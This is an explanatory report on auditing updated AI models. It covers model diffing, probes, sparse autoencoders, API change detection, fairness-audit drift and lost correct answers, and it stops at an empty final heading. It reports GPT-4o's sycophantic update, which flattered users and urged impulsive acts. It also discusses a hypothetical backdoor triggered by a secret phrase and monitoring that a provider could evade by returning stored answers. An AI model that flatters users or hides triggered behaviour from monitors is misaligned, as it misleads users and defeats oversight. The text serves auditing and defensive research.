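# Auditing successive versions of a deployed AI model for internal changes

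## What changes when a model is updated, and what an auditor can compare

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights. Developers keep changing the weights after a model is released, by training it further, patching how it handles dangerous requests, compressing it so that it costs less to run, or replacing it with a successor. One fixed set of weights is a *version*, and an *update* replaces an old version with a new one. An auditor of the old version then has to find out which findings still hold and whether the update introduced anything that nobody has examined.

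An auditor can start by rerunning the old tests, but these only catch problems that somebody anticipated. *Model diffing* compares the internals of two models to find what differs. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the fifty lines that changed rather than all million lines of the program.

The discussion forum LessWrong traces the phrase "model diffing" to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, posted on 1 November 2019 by the researcher Evan Hubinger under the name evhub (evhub, 2019). The post gives Hubinger's interpretation of what Olah, then head of the Clarity team at OpenAI, believed. The team wanted a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changed during training. The post also describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher tampers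 with an image classifier, for example so that it labels pictures of both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. Olah later worked on model diffing at Anthropic, where Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied it to deployed systems in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They proposed reviewing a model's safety "by focusing on how it has changed from a previously deployed model".

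### Kinds of update

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the responses they want and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. This turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Distillation today usually means the same procedure with responses written by a stronger model. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way, from 800,000 samples (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A safety patch is a small amount of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning aimed at one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

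Compression changes a model without further training. A common form stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which rounds every weight slightly. A new architecture is the most drastic change, because the number of layers or the width of the network may differ and no weight in the successor corresponds to a weight in its predecessor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that new releases often have new architectures.

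The number of weights that change depends heavily on the kind of training. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that kept exactly the same stored value. Supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged. For example, supervised fine-tuning turned Qwen3-8B-Base into Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT and left 0.6% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning then turned that model into Klear-Reasoner-8B and left 69.5% unchanged.

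The number of altered weights is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that reinforcement learning edits a small part of the network, though the edited weights were scattered over nearly all the weight matrices. Part of this effect is rounding. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the usual 16-bit format cannot store a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by roughly 0.002 before its stored value changes. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more steps exceeded this threshold, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They still found that training runs from the same base model tend to alter the same regions.

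### Activations, directions and dictionaries

Most comparisons therefore look at what the weights compute. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

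h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's vector by itself. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 numbers. *Representation drift* is the change in these vectors, on the same text, from one version to the next.

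Many concepts seem to correspond to *directions* in this space. To find a direction for refusal, a researcher subtracts the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. The researcher can then estimate how strongly refusal is present in a new activation by measuring how far it extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

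*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, which is an angle of about 16°.

A model appears to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, an idea known as *superposition*. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three at angles of 120°. If each direction represents a concept, the three interfere with each other somewhat, but it is easy to tell which one is present as long as only one is present at a time. As a result, a single coordinate of a real model's activation rarely corresponds to one concept.

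A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, with a fixed direction and a strength z_i that depends on the input. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|,

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the price of using latents. Take h = (3, 4) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two rebuild h perfectly with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The last one does it alone with strength 5, for 5λ, so training favours that solution. When people can say what a latent represents (French text, say, or legal disclaimers) it counts as a *feature*.

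Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each version and comparing their dictionaries of features does not work well for auditing. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, so the dictionaries would differ even if the model had not changed. This is one reason researchers use crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once.

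A *linear probe* is simpler and needs labelled examples. It is a classifier with the score w · h + b, which might separate harmless prompts like "How can I kill a Python process?" from harmful ones like "How can I kill a person?". It is usually measured by its AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A high AUC shows that the information is present in h, but not that the model uses it.

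Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activations along that direction while it runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, and *ablation* removes their component along it. With the direction (1, 0) and the activation (3, 4), steering by 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Anthropic's researchers found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that seemed to control copyright refusals. When they suppressed the latent, the model attempted song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to write, and when they amplified it, the model treated a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted.

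### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An auditor who has both sets of weights can check whether anything changed by comparing the files, and after any update they will differ. Without the weights, the auditor has to compare the two versions' outputs statistically. An average score can miss changes, since it can hold steady while the new version fails on inputs that the old one got right (negative flips).

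How much a model appears to have changed internally depends on how the change is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model separately on four tasks and compared its activations on held-out examples before and after training. After training on a language-inference task, activations at layer 22 of 26 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the old ones. When both sets of activations were passed through an SAE made for the old version, the resulting latent strengths had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. For refusal training, the two figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

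Chopra takes the lower figures as showing the real effect of fine-tuning, but I would be wary of both the raw cosines and the latent comparisons. Tsatsos notes that a few coordinates with very large values dominate raw cosines in residual streams, so the first figure probably overstates the similarity. A latent in this kind of SAE switches off below a threshold, so a small shift in the activation can produce a large shift in the latents.

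**Do the old measuring tools still work?** Using a probe, latent or dictionary on a later version without retraining it is called *carry-over*, and the amount of drift does not determine whether it succeeds. Tsatsos found that distillation turned the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 30° to 35° in four model families, yet the old probes' AUC on the main test set changed by no more than 0.011. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), by contrast, probes lost accuracy as a model's training continued. A matrix multiplication and a shift, fitted on paired activations without labels, restored them in all nine cases, so the information was still in the model but the probes were no longer aligned with it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) warns that a repaired SAE can regain its accuracy in reconstructing activations while its features remain less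 useful for interpretation.

### New mechanisms and reused ones

A mechanism is the set of activations and computations that together produce a behaviour. It is new if the old version of the model had no working counterpart. Perhaps far more often, an update strengthens an existing mechanism or activates it in situations where it used to be inactive. The difference matters to an auditor because earlier findings about an existing mechanism may still apply, whereas no one has reviewed a new one.

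Reinforcement learning is a convenient setting for measuring this reuse. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs successive checkpoints through the same SAE and records each feature's change in mean strength and its firing rate, the share of examples on which it is active. A higher mean with a steady firing rate suggests that the model is using the same mechanism more strongly, while a higher firing rate suggests that it is using the mechanism in new contexts. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) likewise places features on a spectrum from weakened to amplified, with no sharp line between old and new features.

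An update can also give a new effect to a direction that the old model already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops with a "wait" and tries another approach. They ran the same reasoning traces through the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek distillation and computed a backtracking direction from each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Steering the distilled model with the base model's direction made it backtrack, but steering the base model with either direction did not. So the representation existed before the update, and distillation added a use for it. The result covers only one pair of models. The direction is also active in too many other contexts to work as a detector of backtracking, so it is at most one part of the mechanism.

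Experiments of this sort suggest how to sort a difference once an auditor has found it:

| Can a probe read it in the old version? | Does steering the old version produce the behaviour? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Old mechanism, now stronger or active in new contexts |
| Yes | No | Old representation with a new use |
| Only after realignment | Yes, with the realigned direction | Old mechanism stored along a rotated direction |
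| No, even after realignment | No | Candidate for a new mechanism |

The auditor should also ablate the direction in the new version, to check that the behaviour depends on it at all. The last row can only ever be a candidate, because the auditor may have probed the wrong layer or steered at the wrong strength. Ward and colleagues got their effect mainly around layer 10 and only at moderate strengths. Barez and colleagues add that failing to find an SAE feature in the old version, for example one for confessing past faults, does not prove that the old version lacked a representation that could steer it towards that behaviour.

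An auditor can probably expect fine-tuning mostly to reweight a model's existing behaviour. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) start from this hypothesis in *Diff Mining*, because fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. Earlier experiments that Tsatsos reviews support it. In one, a fine-tuned model kept track of which object belongs to whom with the same components as its base model, but more effectively. This is only a tendency, though. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a feature absent from the original training while leaving the old ones intact. The networks in the proof are far smaller than a language model, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

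### What each comparison requires

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can still compare behaviour. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the differences between two models' responses. It did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though its descriptions were usually more abstract. These descriptions cover differences in what the models do, but don't establish whether a new mechanism or an old one is responsible.

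An auditor can learn more from token probabilities. Before picking each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher and colleagues subtract the old version's logits from the new version's on ordinary web text and count which tokens rise most often. If the new version was fine-tuned on cake baking, "cake" may rise even in text unrelated to food, so an auditor can detect a change before it affects any reply. The method requires both versions to split text into the same tokens.

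Probes, SAEs and crosscoders require activations from both versions on the same text, so somebody must usually have kept the old weights. For steering and ablation, the auditor must also be able to change the activations while the model is running.

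## Served models that change without notice: what output tests detect

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation) to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

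OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the update as a combination of adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the causes.

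OpenAI had run four kinds of test before release. It scored the model on fixed datasets covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Expert staff spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. A small share of real users tried the new version in an A/B test. The dataset scores looked good and the A/B users seemed to like the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user data were positive.

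Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to treating issues such as deception, hallucination and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase and promised to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI still depends on testers to notice faults that nobody anticipated, and on managers to listen to the testers.

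*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* later suggested, with a "maybe", that model diffing could have caught the problem, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* said the method "could have hypothetically flagged" the behaviour. Neither work tested this by comparing the two versions of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released. The old version probably had the tendency already, since OpenAI writes of holding it in check. If so, a diff would have shown an existing feature growing stronger, which an auditor could easily overlook among many harmless differences.

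### What providers disclose

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) applies the term "silent update" to any change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure. A new safety classifier or request-routing rule can change what users receive even if the weights stay the same.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on how well they document such changes. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the safety report. A company can also replace a model without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has used that name for several versions. Six companies also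 had terms of service that could discourage outsiders from testing their models. One author did all the scoring from public material and the other checked the evidence, so the individual scores are less certain than the finding that outsiders can't confirm which model is being served.

### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

Outsiders who want to know whether a model has changed therefore have to test it themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to do so. It works on any endpoint (one model offered by one provider over the internet) that returns log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its likeliest next tokens. The procedure has five steps:

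1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the top candidates.
2. Repeat the request N times. The numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, because servers process requests in varying batches and on different chips.
3. Collect another N responses later.
4. For each token i, average its log probability in the earlier set (a_i) and in the later set (b_i). The test statistic is the mean gap over all n tokens, S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.
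5. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and recompute S. After many such splits, the share that give an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.9 and another's from −1.2 to −1.0. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, so S is 0.3. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.3, the p-value is 0.002, so ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to explain the difference.

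A single unrelated letter works as a prompt because fine-tuning or compression usually alters weights throughout the network, and so shifts the probabilities on almost any prompt. To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared the method with two tests that rely on the text of replies. The AUC here measures how well each test separates altered copies from unaltered ones.

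| Test | What it sends | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", one token back | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of reply distributions | 25 prompts, 50 tokens back | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, because the resulting changes were orders of magnitude smaller.

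The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. Most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, but that explains only part of the gap. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 suspected changes in about 11 endpoint-years of observation. The other seven providers, nearly all of them hosts of open models, had 34 in about 32 endpoint-years, roughly four times the rate.

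These changes are unconfirmed because there was no ground truth. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details when the researchers asked, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. To trigger an alarm, S had to exceed 1.0, which means that the typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, and it had to be 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This high threshold made false alarms unlikely, but many small updates could have passed unnoticed. OpenAI's 19 endpoints produced no alarms, which rules out large shifts on the test prompt but not smaller shifts or shifts on other prompts.

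Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, a model always picks its top token, but tiny fluctuations on the server change which of the two is on top, so repeated requests return both. Even a small change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. If the model hasn't changed and the two tokens are equally likely, three requests return the same token a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five test prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

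The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days with this method and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, a host, confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which reported that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had been redirected to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Although only one of the eight changes was confirmed this way, it is useful evidence that the method detects real changes.

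### A fairness audit repeated after a year

A change in a model's probabilities for the letter "x" may make no difference to anyone. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit's conclusions last by running the same fairness audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in all. Each model acted as a venture investor. It read a fixed start-up pitch and a short founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, which signalled gender and one of six origins, and in the university, which was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not. Facchini uses the preference for elite graduates as a large, measurable effect to follow over time, and does not argue that it is unfair.

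Of the four models audited in September 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and route a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts. The average premium it offered elite graduates fell from 16,950 euros in 2025 to 12,966 euros in 2026. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the amounts, fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A premium of 0.30 for founders with French names, relative to those with white American names, disappeared.

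The overall pattern of effects probably changed between the two years, but the audit could not establish with confidence which effects changed. It had thousands of calls but only 36 founder names, and a model may respond to a particular name in its own way. Facchini therefore ran a stricter test that treats the names as the units of evidence. Taken together, the nine measured effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005), but no single effect, including the French one, passed the stricter test after correction for multiple comparisons.

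The successor models all favoured elite graduates too, and the premium was positive in all 16 runs of the audit on the original pitch, across five providers. But its form could change considerably between versions. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave funded elite founders 30,435 euros more than other funded founders, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave them only 9,403 euros more. Over the same change of version, the gap between elite and other founders in the share who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

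### Does audit evidence expire with the version?

Facchini argues from these results that some properties, such as the elite premium, persist from one version to the next and belong to a whole class of models, probably because the models learn from similar data. An audit result, however, describes one model on one date. The provider decides when to replace that model. No contract Facchini examined promises stability or notice of changes to a specific model, and the replies do not reveal a replacement. A company that relies on last year's audit is therefore responsible for a model it does not control, and its evidence may describe a model that has since been replaced. Published notice periods offer limited help. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave three months in the cases Facchini could check.

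The argument's two halves are in tension, because if a property persists across a class, an audit of one member is also evidence about its successors. An auditor who only wanted to know whether gpt-4.1 favours elite graduates could still have relied on the old result a year later. For five of the nine effects, including the elite premium, Facchini could rule out a change of 0.20 or more in Cohen's d. The DeepSeek case better supports the claim that audit results expire, because the old result there would have led an auditor to the wrong measurement. More specific results seem to expire sooner. The size or location of an effect may change in the next version, while its direction may hold for several.

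It is also unclear how much a model varies when nobody updates it. Facchini repeated each of the 2026 audits only once, five weeks later. The premium for gpt-4.1 barely moved, from 0.37 to 0.38, which suggests that its larger change over the year was real. But the premium for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks. The premium for gpt-5.6-sol rose within a single run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, which Facchini interprets as instability in the model. One repeat per model is too few to estimate how often such swings occur.

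Test design also affects what an audit finds. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined bias in hiring, lending and triage decisions and found that a candidate's position in the list had the largest effect. Across five models, no demographic difference survived correction. Facchini used identical prompts, so changes in wording could not be mistaken for changes in the model. But within most models, the premium varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 depending on the start-up's industry, which is more than gpt-4.1 changed in a year, so an audit's exact numbers have limited generality even when the model stays the same.

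Facchini formulated the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data, and presents those results as consistent with it rather than as confirmation. The results do support treating an old audit result as a hypothesis that has to be checked on the new version after an update. Whether a probe or feature dictionary carries over also has to be checked. Facchini recommends logging which model answered every request and repeating an audit when the model changes rather than once a year. Where providers don't announce changes, log-probability tracking could detect them for a few cents and trigger a new audit.

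### Frozen regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun after every change. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes one for language models in settings such as clinical research. It can contain:

- questions with facts that a correct answer must include;
- requests that the model should refuse or redirect;
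- invented names and record numbers that it should not reveal;
- pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's demographic details;
- cases that went wrong in the past.

The test suite runs whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Since a model rarely words an answer the same way twice, the comparison with earlier results flags broken requirements, such as a missing fact or a weakened refusal, but not differences in phrasing.

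*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple number for comparing two versions on such a suite. Let g_t(x) be the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. The drift is then

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the share of requests whose outcome type changed. If an update makes a model refuse 30 out of 1,000 requests that it used to answer, and answer 30 that it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same but D is 0.06. The 60 affected requests are the ones to inspect. D does not register a change in an answer's content, so a model that went on answering but became sycophantic would score zero. *RADE* therefore pairs it with scoring of correctness, and adds a set of fresh requests to the frozen one.

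Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that companies building on a model write down minimum requirements, test each area of risk separately, and hold back any update that falls short. For a coding assistant, the requirements might be that over 95% of database functions pass their tests, all structured output is valid, and no code violates security rules. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another, but within an area, new passes can still offset negative flips (cases the old version passed and the new one fails). A company can only hold back an update if the provider keeps the old version available.

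Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, three to five times each. Database and authentication code stayed stable overall, but output varied more on tasks that required strictly formatted data. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which the researchers take as a hint that the model had changed without notice.

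That hint is weak because a model that fails a task one time in five will still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time, so a pass followed by a failure can occur without any update. The researchers also used Claude's web interface, which does not show exact version identifiers, and several of their comparisons were between models of different sizes rather than successive versions. They chose their thresholds by intuition and had no way to measure how much relevant behaviour their prompts covered. The study shows that a small team can build such a suite, but it does not estimate how many harmful updates the suite would stop.

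### From a detected change to its cause

Output tests can establish that something in a served system changed, and a test suite can also show which of the tested behaviours changed. The cause is harder to determine, because fine-tuning, compression, a new system prompt and new server software can all shift the same log probabilities. Facchini's review of provider documents describes how Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. Users could receive different replies after such a change, but a comparison of the model's activations on the same text would find no difference. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced gpt-4.1 or only changed how it served the model.

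A harmful change can also look harmless, which is a more serious problem for safety. Suppose an update trains a model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase. The training would probably change the probabilities for "x", but so would a harmless fine-tune, and the replies would look normal until someone typed the phrase. A test that raises no alarm doesn't rule out a change either, because a small LoRA update can fall below the threshold, and a provider could recognise the monitoring requests and return stored answers.

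Auditors can look for differences without deciding in advance what to test. Kempf and colleagues did this by comparing replies, and found undocumented differences between the preview and stable releases of a Gemini model. They also tried their two methods on a version of Google's Gemma that had been fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. Both methods detected a real side effect of the fine-tuning, shorter and less detailed answers, but neither detected the assumption about the user.

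## Correct answers lost in an upgrade: does internal drift predict them?

One of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark describes a dance teacher with 5 classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who pay $15 each. The open-weight model Qwen2.5 correctly answered that she makes $7,425 a week. Its successor, Qwen3, assumed one class per weekday and answered $2,925. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use this case to illustrate a *negative flip*. The *negative flip rate* is the share of the old version's correct answers that the update loses:

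NFR = Pr[new version wrong | old version right].

Suppose the old version gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 760. If the new version fails on 60 of the questions that the old one got right, it has kept 640 correct answers and added 120. Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points, while the negative flip rate is 60/700, or 8.6%.

Yan and colleagues defined the rate for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), and Xie and colleagues applied it to language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). Yan's version divides by the total number of questions, which would give 6% here, so published rates are not always comparable.

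An auditor with the weights of both versions might hope to find correct answers lost in the upgrade without grading every reply, by looking at the questions where the model's activations changed most.

### Real losses and random ones

Upgrades to large commercial models can lose correct answers. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably regressed only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. The average score rose in six of their nine comparisons, but 4.4% to 8.3% of questions in those six reliably regressed. They chose benchmarks that the models sometimes fail, so the rates are probably lower on easier work.

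Some of the losses were in formatting. On an instruction-following benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict grading, but only 0.04 points below it when the grader ignored surface formatting.

A single reply per question is a poor guide to which answers an update has lost. When Xu and Wu drew one reply at random from each model, they saw 175 apparent negative flips across the nine comparisons, but only 87 were reliable regressions. More than half of the 202 reliable regressions in the data did not show up in the single replies. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar mismatch for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Of 425 questions whose success rate over ten sampled replies had reliably changed, 179 showed no change in a single run at temperature zero. That run also flagged 83 questions that had not reliably changed, out of 329 flagged in total.

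Sheng and Lu also identify each flip by comparing a single temperature-zero reply from each version. Those flips are real for a system that always picks the most likely token, but some reflect near-ties between tokens rather than a lost ability.

### Seven signals and a test of their added value

Sheng and Lu studied five updates within model families: Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama-3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, and Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. They treated a sixth, Llama-2 to Llama-3, as a boundary case because the new version is so much stronger. All the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three of the signals use one version at a time:

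- *Confidence* is the probability of the chosen option, or the average log probability per token of a written answer.
- *Logit margin* is the gap between the scores of the top two options.
- *Attention entropy* measures how widely the last layer spreads its attention over the prompt.

The other four compare the versions. *Output divergence* measures how far apart their probabilities for the answer options are, and *token-level divergence* does the same at each token of a written answer. *Likelihood drift* asks how much more or less probable an answer has become. For the old version's answer y_old and the new version's answer y_new, it is

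D_old = NLL_new(y_old) − NLL_old(y_old)

D_new = NLL_old(y_new) − NLL_new(y_new),

where NLL is the average negative log probability per token. If the old version gave its own answer an average log probability of −0.2 and the new version gives the same text −0.5, D_old is 0.3.

Overall representation drift is

1 − cos(h_old, h_new),

where the two vectors are the versions' last-layer activations on the same text. A cosine similarity of 0.96 is thus a drift of 0.04. The formula needs vectors of equal length, so Sheng and Lu could compute it for only three of the five main updates.

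They then tried to predict which of the old version's correct answers the new version would get wrong. The baseline was a simple classifier that used only the new version's confidence. They added one signal at a time and measured the change in AUC on held-out questions. A signal that duplicates confidence doesn't raise the baseline's AUC, even if it has a high AUC by itself.

### Results by task

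The ranges below cover the five main updates, except those for representation drift, which cover three. Likelihood drift is measured on the new version's answer, and representation drift is measured at the last token.

| Benchmark | Negative flip rate | AUC of confidence alone | Change from likelihood drift | Change from representation drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25–29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | not applicable | −0.046 to +0.041 |
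| GPQA (multiple choice) | 29–47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | not applicable | −0.020 to +0.004 |
| GSM8K (simpler maths) | 3–24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | −0.009 to +0.009 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 5–55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | −0.006 to +0.025 |
| HumanEval (code) | 10–25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | −0.138 to −0.010 |
| MBPP (code) | 10–14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | −0.041 to −0.020 |

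On multiple choice and simpler maths, the new version's confidence was usually enough to predict negative flips. Output divergence appeared to do far better on multiple choice, but that result is nearly circular. When the old version got a question right, any change of answer is a negative flip, so output divergence comes close to measuring the flip itself. Sheng and Lu therefore report it separately.

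Likelihood drift helped more often on harder maths and code. It gave clear gains on MATH for three updates and improved the prediction on MBPP for four. The largest gain, 0.215 on HumanEval, was for the Gemma update, where confidence alone did worse than guessing. Sheng and Lu suggest, but did not test, that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, which confidence captures well, while a program that the model writes fluently and confidently can fail because of a mistake anywhere in it. Combining several cross-version signals rarely beat the best single one.

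Representation drift was an inconsistent predictor of lost answers. On GSM8K, last-token drift used alone had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.59. Averaging the activations over the whole answer raised it to 0.77 for the Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 update, but gave only 0.61 for the Llama update and 0.50 for Mistral. On MATH, the averaged drift added 0.135 for the same Qwen pair, more than any other signal. An auditor would therefore need marked examples from each update to learn whether drift is informative there.

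Those tests assume that the old version's correct answers are already known. When Sheng and Lu dropped this assumption and searched for negative flips among all the questions, the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence probably also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. The AUC of likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as on MBPP for the Llama update, where it dropped only from 0.74 to 0.72.

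The results for code are the least certain, because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval. Sheng and Lu did not measure drift in earlier layers, which might predict flips better than drift in the last layer. A given coordinate may also have different roles in two versions even if their vectors have the same length, so part of the measured drift may be a harmless change of coordinates.

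### Sending risky requests back to the old version

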